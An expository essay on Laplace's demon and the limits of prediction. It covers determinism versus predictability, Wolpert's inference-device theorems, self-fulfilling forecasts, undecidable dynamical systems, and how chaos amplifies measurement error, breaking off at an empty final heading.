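# Laplace's demon and the limits of prediction in climate, cancer and human psychology

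## Laplace's demon and what a perfect prediction would need

Laplace's demon is an imaginary intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and can work out from this the entire past and future of the universe. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in 1814, in the opening pages of a book on probability. He called it an intelligence, and the name "demon" came later. Philosophers and physicists use it to explain determinism, the claim that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix its state at every other time.

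The demon also provides a standard for judging forecasts. Astronomers can predict eclipses thousands of years ahead, while weather forecasters still give probabilities, although the air obeys the same laws of motion as the planets. Tumours and brains also obey physical laws, but nobody can predict in detail what a given tumour or person will do next year. Forecasts fall short of the demon's partly because of poor data, partly because of poor models, and partly because of limits that no forecaster could ever overcome.

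### What Laplace wrote, and why

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), Laplace asks the reader to think of the universe as a chain of causes, in which each state results from the one before it and produces the one after. He then supposes an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. Laplace writes that it could express the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula, and that for it "nothing would be uncertain".

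Laplace's demon needs the complete and correct laws, the complete state of the world at some instant, and enough computing power to work out what follows from them. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) call these dynamical, observational and computational omniscience in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. A forecaster can fall short on any of the three, and it matters a good deal which one.

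Laplace introduced the demon in a book about probability to explain why people need probability. He says that astronomy gives only a "feeble idea" of such an intelligence and that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. His example of progress is a comet whose long tail terrified Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley later recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted the comet's return as confirmation of the prediction. He thought that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that people cannot forecast it because they know too little about it.

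For Laplace, probability measures what a person can reasonably expect given partial knowledge. He illustrates this with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white ones. For someone who does not know which urn is which, a ball drawn from urn C has a one-in-three chance of being black. If that person learns that urn A holds only white balls, the chance rises to one half, and if they learn the same of urn B, it becomes a certainty, even though the contents of urn C have not changed.

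Laplace was not the first to have the idea. Van Strien (2021), in *Was physics ever deterministic?*, cites a similar statement from 1758 by the Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich, and a 1773 lecture in which Laplace expressed the idea. Boscovich was more careful than Laplace, because he said a predictor needs the speed and direction of every particle as well as its position, while Laplace left out speed and direction. Boscovich also made an exception for movements that come from free will. Laplace's passage became widely known only after the German physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond popularised it in an 1872 lecture.

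Laplace also did not prove that the laws of mechanics allow only one future. Van Strien argued in *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014) that he could not have, because the proof depends on a theorem about differential equations that mathematicians developed later. Laplace relied on general philosophical principles, chiefly that nothing happens without a sufficient cause. According to van Strien, physicists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries more often expected determinism to hold than established that it did.

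### One ball on a billiard table

A single ball on a billiard table with a round post in the middle is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary of prediction. We ignore friction for now. The ball's state is its position, speed and direction. More generally, the state of a system is everything about it at one moment that, together with its laws, determines what happens next.

In *Strong Determinism*, Chen (2022) defines determinism precisely. If two possible worlds obey the same laws and agree at any one time, they agree at all times. For example, if the balls on two identical billiard tables start in exactly the same state, they will move in the same way forever. The definition does not involve anyone who measures or calculates.

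Predictability is how well a given predictor, with given data and computing power, can say what a system will do. The physicist Jean Bricmont, in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, distinguishes it from determinism with the example of a clock in a locked drawer. Nobody can see the hands, so nobody can predict where they will point, yet the clock runs as regularly as before. A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. Even if every coin toss were pure chance, a statistician could still predict that about half of a million tosses would come up heads. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, concludes that determinism and predictability have no logical connection for human beings and other finite predictors.

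The post in the middle of the table makes the ball's motion chaotic. Chaos is the behaviour of a deterministic system in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially on average. Two balls on almost the same path stay close together when they bounce off a straight cushion, but the curved post sends them off at noticeably different angles, and each further hit on the post widens the gap. Collisions between balls have the same effect, because the balls are curved. Crutchfield, Farmer and colleagues (1986), in *Chaos*, an article in *Scientific American*, describe a player with perfect control of the cue and balls that lose almost no energy. If the player's calculation left out the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the galaxy, the prediction would be wrong after one minute. (On a real table, friction stops the balls well before that.)

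Now suppose a camera measures the ball's starting direction slightly wrongly. The resulting mistake in the forecast is called initial-condition error. A forecaster who knows roughly how inaccurate the camera is can allow for this by simulating a thousand balls, each with a slightly different start that fits the camera's reading. A set of many model runs with slightly different starts or settings is called an ensemble. If 700 of the simulated balls are in the left half of the table after ten seconds, the forecast is a 70 percent chance that the real ball will be there.

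The quality of that forecast depends on how well a simpler method would have done. Someone who knows only the shape of the table can always give a 50 percent chance for each half. A forecast's skill is how much better it is than a simple reference like this. As the simulated balls spread out evenly over the table, the ensemble's answer also drifts towards 50 percent, and its skill falls to zero. The forecast horizon is the time at which the skill reaches zero.

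Model error, by contrast, comes from wrong or simplified equations, for example if the forecaster's program leaves out friction or treats the cushions as perfectly springy. A better camera does not reduce this error, and neither does simulating more balls, since they all follow the same wrong equations.

Frigg and colleagues use a simulated fish pond to show how much a small model error can matter. They give the demon two apprentices, both with unlimited computing power. The senior apprentice knows the true law for how the fish population changes from week to week but can measure the population only roughly. The freshman apprentice has the same rough measurements and a slightly wrong law. On a scale where 0 is an empty pond and 1 a full one, the two laws never differ by more than about 0.005 in a single week. Both apprentices start from the same ensemble of 1,024 possible populations. Their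 forecasts overlap fairly well at weeks two and four but are almost completely separate by week eight. The senior apprentice's forecast still covers the true population, while the freshman's gives it very little probability and gives high probability to populations that do not occur.

Frigg and colleagues conclude that model error is a more serious limit than uncertainty about the starting conditions, because forecasters can turn that uncertainty into reliable probabilities but have no comparable remedy for a wrong law. Their example of an invented pond shows that a nearly correct model can still give badly wrong probabilities. One invented pond and one starting point are limited support for the broader conclusion, although they also offer a general mathematical argument. The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have rejected the conclusion in a series of papers. Frigg and Smith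 (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail, and they limit their own claim to models whose dynamics are structurally unstable, meaning that a slight change to the equations can change the behaviour substantially. How many real forecasting models are structurally unstable is a separate question.

### Does chaos refute Laplace?

Many accounts of chaos say that it proved Laplace wrong. Education Week (1989) quoted a physicist who said that chaos "eliminates the Laplacian fantasy of deterministic predictability". *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) opens with a passage from Laplace and credits the meteorologist Edward Lorenz with showing, in 1963, that deterministic predictability was an illusion. Crutchfield and colleagues write of the "downfall of Laplacian determinism" and say Laplace once boasted that he could predict the future for the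 rest of time, given the position and velocity of every particle. Their article also reprints a passage from 1776 in which Laplace says close to the opposite. He writes that people cannot be certain about the vast majority of phenomena because they do not know the causes, events are complex and their mathematics is imperfect, and that this is why they need a theory of probability.

The chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers went further and argued that the laws themselves need rethinking. Stengers and Prigogine (1984), in *The Challenge to Science*, hold that determinism applies only to simple, limiting cases, such as matter left to settle in a closed box, and that randomness is the rule in nature. Prigogine (1997) argued that instability leads to laws of nature that are expressed as probabilities and have no place for exact trajectories. One argument for this view,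 which Bricmont quotes and disputes, is that measurement and computation never pick out a single exact trajectory, only a set of them, so a realistic description should drop the single trajectory.

Bricmont replies with the example of a billiard ball on a chaotic table. If a physicist describes the ball only by probabilities, they soon spread almost evenly over the whole table, yet anyone who looks sees the ball in one definite place. The probabilities describe what the physicist knows about the ball, and treating them as a complete description of the ball confuses the two. Bricmont adds that chaos helps the case for determinism. If every system that obeyed Newton's laws had to end up repeating itself, the irregular behaviour so common in nature would have been hard to reconcile with those laws. Chaos shows that fixed rules can produce such behaviour. He concludes that, apart from quantum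 mechanics, nothing in the discoveries about chaos would force anyone to change "a single word" of Laplace's text.

Bricmont is right about what Laplace wrote. The demon knows the exact starting state, so there is no small error for chaos to magnify, and Laplace never claimed that people could know that state. He could have agreed with Prigogine (1989) that precise forecasting is impossible in an unstable world. The argument about trajectories is harder to accept because it draws a conclusion about what exists from what people can measure.

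The popular accounts do criticise a view, though, that was common among scientists long after Laplace. According to Crutchfield and colleagues, people assumed until recently that precise prediction only required gathering and processing enough information. At the three-hundredth anniversary of Newton's *Principia*, the mathematician James Lighthill apologised to the educated public, on behalf of his colleagues, for having spread false ideas about the determinism of Newtonian systems. Bricmont quotes the apology as a perfect example of the confusion, because researchers had disproved the predictability of those systems, not their determinism.

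Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, defends Laplace on similar grounds in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026). He suggests that Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* helped to spread the misreading. He calls the demon a "straw man" and says Laplace's real point comes two pages later, where Laplace attributes the difference between a planet and a molecule of air to human ignorance. Lawrence is right about the essay's purpose, but "straw man" goes too far. Laplace asserts determinism in his own voice, uses it as a premise in his case for probability, and extends it even to the human will, which he says cannot act without a motive that determines it.

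### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the disagreement about the demon comes from confusing three questions. Do the laws of nature and the present state of the world fix its future? If they do, could a being inside the world compute that future? And how well can people forecast it with the data, models and computers they have now?

Whether the future is fixed depends on the fundamental laws, and physicists disagree about what those laws imply. Many take quantum mechanics to show that determinism is false, but there are deterministic versions of the theory, such as David Bohm's. Frigg and colleagues note that if the laws do involve chance, the demon would give perfect probabilities. Scholars also disagree about whether classical physics is deterministic. López-Corredoira (2016), in *Against Free Will in the Contemporary Natural Sciences*, maintains that nobody can refute determinism in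 classical physics without refuting classical physics itself. Hoefer's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible counterexample by the philosopher John Norton, in which a ball rests on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there forever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any moment in any direction. Some philosophers doubt that the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system. Werndl, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, argues that the answer depends on what one takes Newtonian mechanics to be.

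Unlike Laplace's demon, a being inside the world would have to predict its own instruments, memory and calculations. Hoefer holds that no such being could have enough computing power to predict the actual future in a world remotely like ours, and David Wolpert has proved that no two computing devices can completely predict each other. These limits apply even if only one future is possible.

The questions call for different kinds of evidence. Observation alone may never settle whether the future is fixed because, as Werndl explains, a deterministic model and a model with built-in chance can fit the same observations equally well. Van Kampen (1991) goes further in *Determinism and predictability*, arguing that Laplace's determinism has no real content because nobody can verify or falsify it, whereas predictability holds to some degree that depends on the phenomenon. The evidence on what a being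 inside the world could compute comes mostly from proofs and the mathematics of chaos. These can rule out a perfect predictor, but they don't show how well an imperfect one will predict tomorrow's rain or a patient's next scan. To find that out, researchers have to run simulations, repeat experiments and score forecasts against what happened. A good score is direct evidence that people can predict something with present methods, but a poor score is harder to interpret because better data or a better model might have improved it.

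## Proofs that no predictor can answer every question about its own world

Laplace did not say whether his demon was part of the world it predicted. A predictor inside the world would also have to predict its own workings, and several arguments use this fact to show that it could not correctly answer every question about that world. These arguments do not depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. Another group of proofs, from the theory of computation, shows that no general method can work out the long-run behaviour of certain systems, even when their current state is known exactly.

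### A box that does the opposite of what is forecast

Imagine a box with a red light and a green light. When someone types in a forecast of which light will come on next, the box turns on the other one. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that an ordinary deterministic machine can do this. Now suppose that a predictor inside the same deterministic world knows the laws and the complete state of the world at some past time, and has to type in its forecast. The laws and that state fix which light will come on, so the predictor should be able to calculate the answer, but whichever colour it types in will be wrong.

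The argument is several decades old. Karl Popper made a similar one about classical physics, Donald MacKay wrote about the problem in 1960, and in 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven presented it as a limit on predicting human behaviour. In Scriven's version, nobody has to announce the forecast. The device has the same information as the predictor, simulates its calculation and does the opposite of what it predicts, so the outcome may depend on which of the two calculates faster. Extra speed doesn't help the predictor if it must reveal its forecast before the device acts, as in Ismael's version.

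Dorst explains in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor cannot correctly forecast what the box will do if the box receives the forecast and works properly. The predictor can be right about the box if it keeps its forecast to itself.

The blog post *Laplace's Demon* (2014) discusses Josef Rukavicka's one-page version of the argument, in which you ask a machine whether you will watch television or listen to the radio this evening, then do whichever it didn't predict. The post objects that this assumes free choice, and that the machine might need more than a day to predict one day ahead. In the comments, a reader answered the first objection by replacing the person with a machine that says "no" when it hears "yes" and "yes" when it hears "no". The same reader concluded that the argument rules out only a predictor that must answer on demand, make its forecasts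 public and never be wrong. That seems the right reading of the red and green box as well.

Philosophers still disagree about what the predictor lacks. Perhaps it cannot measure the world exactly, but Dorst replies that someone could build the box so that small errors make no difference, for example by having the green light come on whenever a lever is within a certain range. Ismael answers that a predictor inside the world can never know that its information is complete, however many facts it collects. In a Newtonian world, even a very long list of past events does not fix what happens next, because an object not on the list could exert a force.

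Relativity makes this worse because some influences on tomorrow's events are still too far away for anyone to detect. According to *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025), if an electromagnetic pulse were going to destroy all life on Earth in two days, nobody could know about it in time. Dorst finds Ismael's answer inadequate too. He prefers the view that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, so the laws depend partly on future events.

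### Wolpert's two theorems

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert showed that the predictor's own answer can replace the box. He set out the theory in full in *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) and more simply in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017).

Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y. For each history u in U, X(u) is the device's setup, including the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

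Let Γ(u) be the quantity that someone wants to predict, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" That is, in every history u where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is +1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise. A device can meet this definition however it reaches its answers, even if it is right by accident.

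Wolpert illustrates this with a universe that has only three possible histories. The first four columns of this table show his example with the sky at noon as the quantity. The last column adds a fact about the device.

| History | Question | Device's answer | Sky at noon | Is the device's answer no? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | Will it be cloudy? | Yes | Cloudy | No |
| b | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy | Yes |
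| c | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear | Yes |

The device is right about the sky in all three histories, but if we treat its answers as answers to the question in the last column, they are wrong in every row.

Wolpert's first theorem generalizes this by showing that every device has something it cannot infer. The proof is to ask the device, "Will your answer be no?" A yes is wrong because the device did not answer no, and a no is wrong because it did. In Wolpert's notation, a correct answer would require Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is either +1 or −1. A different setup cannot help, because the proof does not use X.

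Wolpert shows how to turn this question into one about the future state of the universe. Suppose a device in a deterministic, classical universe displays its answer at 11 a.m. There is a set of possible states of the universe at 11 in which the display reads "yes", and the laws of physics determine what each of them becomes by noon. Before 11, we ask the device whether the universe at noon will be outside the resulting set of noon states. The correct answer is yes exactly when the display does not read "yes". Giving the device more time or putting the correct answer into its program makes no difference.

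Wolpert argues that the theorem also applies to a team of demons, even if each handles questions that the others get wrong and an overseer picks the right demon for each question. The whole team, including the overseer, counts as one device, so there is a question that the team gets wrong.

A separate device may still be able to infer the first device's answer, but Wolpert proves in his second theorem that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

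Suppose that two distinguishable devices, Bob and Alice, could infer each other. Then Bob has a setup in which he correctly answers "Is Alice's answer yes?", so his answer must be the same as hers. Alice has a setup in which she correctly answers "Is Bob's answer no?", so her answer must be the opposite of his. Because the devices are distinguishable, there is a possible history with both setups. In that history their answers would have to be both the same and opposite, which is a contradiction. Without distinguishability, one device's setup could restrict the other's so that the two setups never occur together, and the devices might then be able to infer each other. The proof also implies that in a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

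Neither proof relies on particular laws of physics. Both theorems hold even in a finite classical universe without chaos, and they apply even to devices that could solve problems no ordinary computer can, or send signals faster than light. But the theorems rule out very little. The first shows only that each device has some question it cannot answer, and Wolpert also proves that for any given quantity there is a possible device that infers it. He adds that the limits are often not relevant, since people usually want to predict some particular set of things.

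### Forecasts that come true once announced

Any forecast given to the red and green box will be wrong. Many other forecasts also change what they forecast, but a forecaster can sometimes allow for this. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that under certain conditions a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can publish one that still comes true.

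Suppose that a candidate would win 62 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of victory makes some of her supporters stay at home, and for every point above 50 in the forecast she loses half a point. If f is the published forecast, her actual share is

v = 62 − 0.5 × (f − 50).

A pollster who publishes the original figure of 62 will be wrong, because the candidate loses six points and gets 56. If the pollster publishes 58 instead, the candidate loses four points and gets exactly 58.

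Mathematicians call 58 a fixed point of the formula, a number that the formula turns into itself. A formula always has at least one fixed point if the forecast and the result both lie between 0 and 100 and the result never jumps as the forecast changes. On a graph of the result against the forecast, the curve starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so an unbroken curve must meet the line somewhere.

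No forecast given to the box can come true because its response jumps between only two outputs, and forecasting either one produces the other. Voters could in principle respond in the same way. If any forecast above 50 percent left the candidate with 45 percent of the vote, and any forecast of 50 percent or less gave her 55 percent, no published forecast would come true.

Wolpert makes a related point in his 2007 paper, where he rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about a person's future cannot account for the effect of that person learning it. He cites adaptive control theory, the mathematics of controllers that adjust to the system they are steering. The pollster's difficulty is mostly practical. She has to know the formula, and only experiments can show how people respond to forecasts about themselves. There may also be several fixed points, in which case her choice of forecast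 helps decide the result.

### Systems that no general method can predict

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, the Turing machine. Its head moves along an endless tape of symbols, one square at a time. At each step it reads a symbol and follows a fixed table of rules that tell it what to write and which way to move. Such a machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can.

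Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. His argument resembles the one about the box. If there were such a method, someone could write a program that applies it to any program and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping otherwise. When applied to itself, this program would stop only if it did not stop, so the method cannot exist. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single method gives the right answer in every case, though individual cases may still be easy.

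*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) showed that a single particle bouncing between mirrors can behave like a Turing machine. Two numbers give the particle's position each time it passes upwards through a certain flat surface. Their digits represent the machine's tape, with one number for each side of the head. Curved mirrors stretch the pattern of possible positions in one direction and squeeze it in the other, which shifts the digits by one place, much as multiplying by ten moves a decimal point. Different parts of the surface have different sets of mirrors, which carry out the machine's different rules. The machine completes one step each time the particle returns to the surface.

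In this system, the program stops when the particle reaches a particular region of the surface. Turing's proof implies that no general method can determine, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever get there, even if the forecaster knows the starting position exactly. It is also undecidable whether the particle will ever repeat its path. Moore gives the example of a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and stops only if it finds one. The theorem was still an open problem in 1990, so a forecaster would have had to settle it to say whether the machine would ever stop.

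Moore contrasts this with ordinary chaos. In a textbook chaotic system, a forecaster needs roughly one more digit of the starting state for each further step. Given those digits, the forecaster can predict the state a hundred steps ahead simply by looking a hundred places further along. Moore's particle allows no such shortcut in general. If it has not reached the region after a million steps, it still might, and the best a forecaster can do is follow it and see. Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility. Small differences in the starting position typically grow more slowly than exponentially in Moore's systems, so growing errors are not the source of the difficulty.

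Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) surveys undecidable questions that researchers have since found in several other parts of physics. One concerns the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest energy state. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf designed an imaginary material that has a gap if a given computation stops and no gap if it runs forever. Therefore, no general method can determine from a description of a material's particles whether the material has a gap. In 2024 Cubitt and two other colleagues described a material that changes phase in a growing magnetic field, at a point that no method can predict. Physicists can still calculate the properties of many particular materials.

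Fluids can compute too. In 2021 Eva Miranda and three colleagues described a flow without internal friction in which the path of a floating object imitates a Turing machine. Whether the object ever reaches a certain region is undecidable. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025), Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues extended this to fluids with friction, which obey the Navier-Stokes equations. Their flow is steady, meaning the fluid's speed and direction at each point never change, yet the long-run path of a single particle can be undecidable. However, the flow exists in a specially curved space, and whether a time-varying flow with friction can do the same was still open when they wrote.

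The flexibility of the equations of mechanics makes it less surprising that physical systems can compute. In *Universality in computable dynamical systems*, González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2025) prove that these equations can reproduce any smooth deterministic motion inside a larger system, though they note that the larger system may not be physically possible.

The same doubt applies to the examples above. Moore's particle stores an endless tape in the digits of its position, and no experimenter can place a particle with infinite precision. Quanta Magazine points out that only idealised systems involving something infinite can be truly undecidable. With a finite system, a scientist could in principle list every possible configuration and work out what follows each one. Dyhr and colleagues acknowledge that small disturbances can easily disrupt a system's ability to compute.

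Wolpert told Quanta Magazine that the results are very profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore disagreed, and called it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Scientists do rely on infinite idealisations, for instance when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. The undecidable questions in Moore's system, however, are about whether something will ever happen. A forecaster can find out whether the particle reaches the region within a thousand steps by following it for that long.

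### Demons inside and outside the world

In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the limits on a predictor inside its own universe had always seemed "pretty obvious" to him. He doubted that Laplace would have disagreed, but he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions. Wolpert himself calls the proofs of his demon theorems "almost trivial". Spelling out the assumptions shows exactly which demons the theorems apply to. The argument about the box doesn't apply to a demon inside the world that keeps its answer to itself, but Wolpert's first theorem does, because even an unspoken answer is part of the world's history.

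A demon outside the world escapes both. As Dorst explains, its forecast is not an event in the world, so no box can receive it and no question about the world's future can refer to it. Laplace's description does not require the demon to be inside the world. Undecidability, however, also limits an outside demon if it can only calculate as a computer does. To answer Moore's questions in every case, the demon would need a power that no computer has, such as seeing an entire infinite future at once.

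A demon made of matter would face much tighter limits than these proofs impose. *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* (Vastola, 2020) cites physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that simulating the universe since the Big Bang would take about 10^120 operations on 10^120 bits. Any physical demon has finite memory and speed, and a forecast is useless if it arrives after the event. Vastola concludes that the demon would have to work as scientists do, by measuring what it can and building approximate models good enough for a particular question.

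The proofs in this section make almost no difference to someone forecasting a storm or a tumour. A meteorologist wants to know whether a storm will reach the coast by Thursday, and the storm does not react to the forecast. An oncologist wants to know how large a tumour will be at the next scan. Her forecast may change the treatment, and therefore the tumour, but she can make a separate forecast for each treatment. Both are asking about a fixed date and need only an approximate answer.

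## How chaos turns unavoidable small errors into large ones

A meteorologist tracking a storm never knows exactly what the air is doing now. In a chaotic system, errors too small to measure can grow until they ruin the forecast, even if her equations are perfect and her computer has unlimited power. How long that takes depends on how large the errors are at the start, how fast they grow, and whether small errors grow faster than large ones.

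### Why some error always remains

A thermometer that reads 14.3 degrees cannot distinguish 14.28 from 14.33, and nobody measures most of the air between one weather station and the next. Better instruments add more digits, but always a finite number. Computers also round numbers, so even a forecaster who somehow knew the exact state of the atmosphere would have to round it before calculating.

Quantum mechanics adds a limit that no instrument can overcome. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, narrowing down a particle's position widens the spread of its momentum (its mass times its velocity), so nobody can prepare a particle with exact values of both.

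What quantum mechanics means for Laplace's demon depends on how one interprets the theory. Murthy and Usha Devi (2026) explain in *Causality, determinism and predictability* that the quantum state of an isolated system evolves deterministically, and that small differences between two quantum states do not grow. But the quantum state generally gives only the probabilities of measurement results. On the standard interpretation, there is nothing more to know. A particle doesn't have an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, so the complete list of positions and momenta that the demon starts from does not exist, and the demon could give only probabilities.

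In David Bohm's deterministic version of quantum theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them. *Physics without Determinism* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2019) describes the variables that such theories add as inaccessible in principle. A demon outside the world could use them, but a physicist inside it could not learn them well enough to predict better than the usual probabilities allow. The many-worlds reading is also deterministic. Every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world, and the demon could list all the branches, but an observer still has only probabilities for which outcome they will see. A forecaster inside the world therefore faces the same probabilities on all three readings.

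Del Santo and Gisin also doubt that classical physics was ever deterministic. Its equations determine a single future only if every quantity has infinitely many definite digits, an assumption they call the "principle of infinite precision". They object that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information, while one number with endless random digits would contain an infinite amount. They note that allowing only fractions would rule out a perfect square with sides of exactly one unit, because its diagonal would be √2, which is not a fraction. They propose instead that only finitely many digits are settled at any moment, and that chance settles the later ones as time passes.

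Their proposal keeps the equations of classical physics and makes the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between the two. The limit on information that they rely on comes from black hole physics, which makes it odd support for a claim about Newton's mechanics. They also acknowledge that they need to explain how an undetermined digit takes a definite value, much as physicists need to explain how a quantum measurement produces a single result.

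Norton's dome, on which a resting ball may start to slide at any moment, would make classical physics indeterministic even if all the digits existed. The dome's shape makes the force on the ball proportional to the square root of its distance r from the top. In suitable units, the ball obeys

d²r/dt² = √r.

In one solution, r stays at 0 forever. In others, it stays at 0 until a time T, which can have any value, and then grows as (t − T)⁴/144. The usual theorem that guarantees a single solution does not apply, because the square root rises infinitely steeply at zero. The philosopher Robert Bishop's article *Determinism and Indeterminism*, which has the same title as Werndl's, describes a similar case with a force that depends on the square root of the velocity, and concludes that classical mechanics is not a deterministic theory. No dome made of atoms could have exactly the right shape at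 its tip, so the example concerns what Newton's equations allow and does not affect practical forecasts.

### How much time better measurement buys

Call the starting error δ₀, and suppose that a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches a tolerance Δ. In a chaotic system, a small error grows on average as

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt).

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small differences grow. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. To find the time T at which the error reaches the tolerance, set δ(T) equal to Δ, divide both sides by δ₀ and take logarithms:

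T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, T is roughly the forecast horizon.

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, large improvements in precision extend it only modestly. Cutting the starting error to a tenth raises ln(Δ/δ₀) by ln 10, about 2.3, and so extends the horizon by 2.3/λ, however precise the instrument already was. If errors grow tenfold every ten days, a starting error of one hundredth of the tolerance gives a horizon of 20 days, one thousandth gives 30, and one millionth gives 60.

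Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uses an example to argue that chaos limits what even a superintelligence can predict. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm. The gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the first disk, of radius R, at slightly different points, where the directions its surface faces differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the balls leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the distance L (5 cm) to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. Since 2L/R is 5, every bounce multiplies the gap by at least five.

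After 12 bounces the gap has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 2.4 × 10^8. A gap that began at the width of an atom, 10^-10 m, is now 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the middle of the next disk, the other can miss it. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of a little over three bounces, and making the camera a million times more accurate adds fewer than nine bounces to the forecast.

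The uncertainty principle limits how precisely the ball can be placed, but it matters less for heavier objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at about a metre per second, it would allow a position error of around 10^-17 m, which is small enough to predict about 22 bounces. Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than an atom's width is therefore too strict. Yet this error is ten million times smaller than an atom's width and adds only ten bounces to the forecast. In practice, vibrating atoms and tiny bumps on the disks would make the forecast fail well before 22 bounces.

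### Poincaré's cyclone and Lorenz's printout

As Murthy and Usha Devi recount, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré came across this sensitivity to small errors in the late nineteenth century while studying how three bodies move under one another's gravity. He saw the same problem in the weather. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2024) cites, an error of a tenth of a degree makes the place where a cyclone comes ashore seem a matter of chance. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had noticed similar behaviour earlier, but neither man's work led to a lasting field of research.

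The meteorologist Edward Lorenz rediscovered it by accident. Emanuel (2011), in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, recounts that Lorenz wanted to test a claim popular among statistical forecasters that linear regression would do at least as well as solving the equations of motion. Linear regression predicts the weather from a weighted sum of past measurements. It can easily reproduce a repeating pattern, so Lorenz needed artificial weather that never repeated. He settled on 12 equations and ran them on a small computer in his office.

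In 1961 Lorenz wanted a closer look at one run of his computer weather model. He typed in 12 numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the machine. About an hour later, the new run had drifted so far from the old one that they differed as much as two randomly chosen states. The computer calculated with six decimal places but printed only three, so the numbers he typed in were wrong by less than one part in a thousand. Lorenz realised that if the atmosphere behaved in the same way, long-range weather forecasts would be impossible.

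He then looked for simpler equations that behaved like this. A colleague, Barry Saltzman, showed him a seven-variable model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below. In one irregular run, four of the variables settled down to zero. Lorenz built his famous 1963 model from the other three:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − bz

The variable x describes how fast the fluid turns over, y and z describe its temperature, and σ, r and b are fixed numbers. For some values of these numbers, the state circles one of two wing-shaped regions, crosses to the other at irregular times, and never repeats itself. Most physicists at the time assumed behaviour this complicated needed many interacting parts.

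Errors in the model grow unevenly. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows that a small ring of starting states stays together if it begins in one part of a wing but spreads over both wings if it begins elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives a numerical example in which an error grows fourfold, then threefold, shrinks to a third, grows fourfold again and finally doubles. The error grows 32-fold over the five steps, an average of one doubling per step, but a forecaster who started just before the third step would first see it shrink. The horizon formula also gives an average, and an ensemble can show whether today's forecast is likely to last longer or shorter than that.

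### Errors that spread from small scales to large ones

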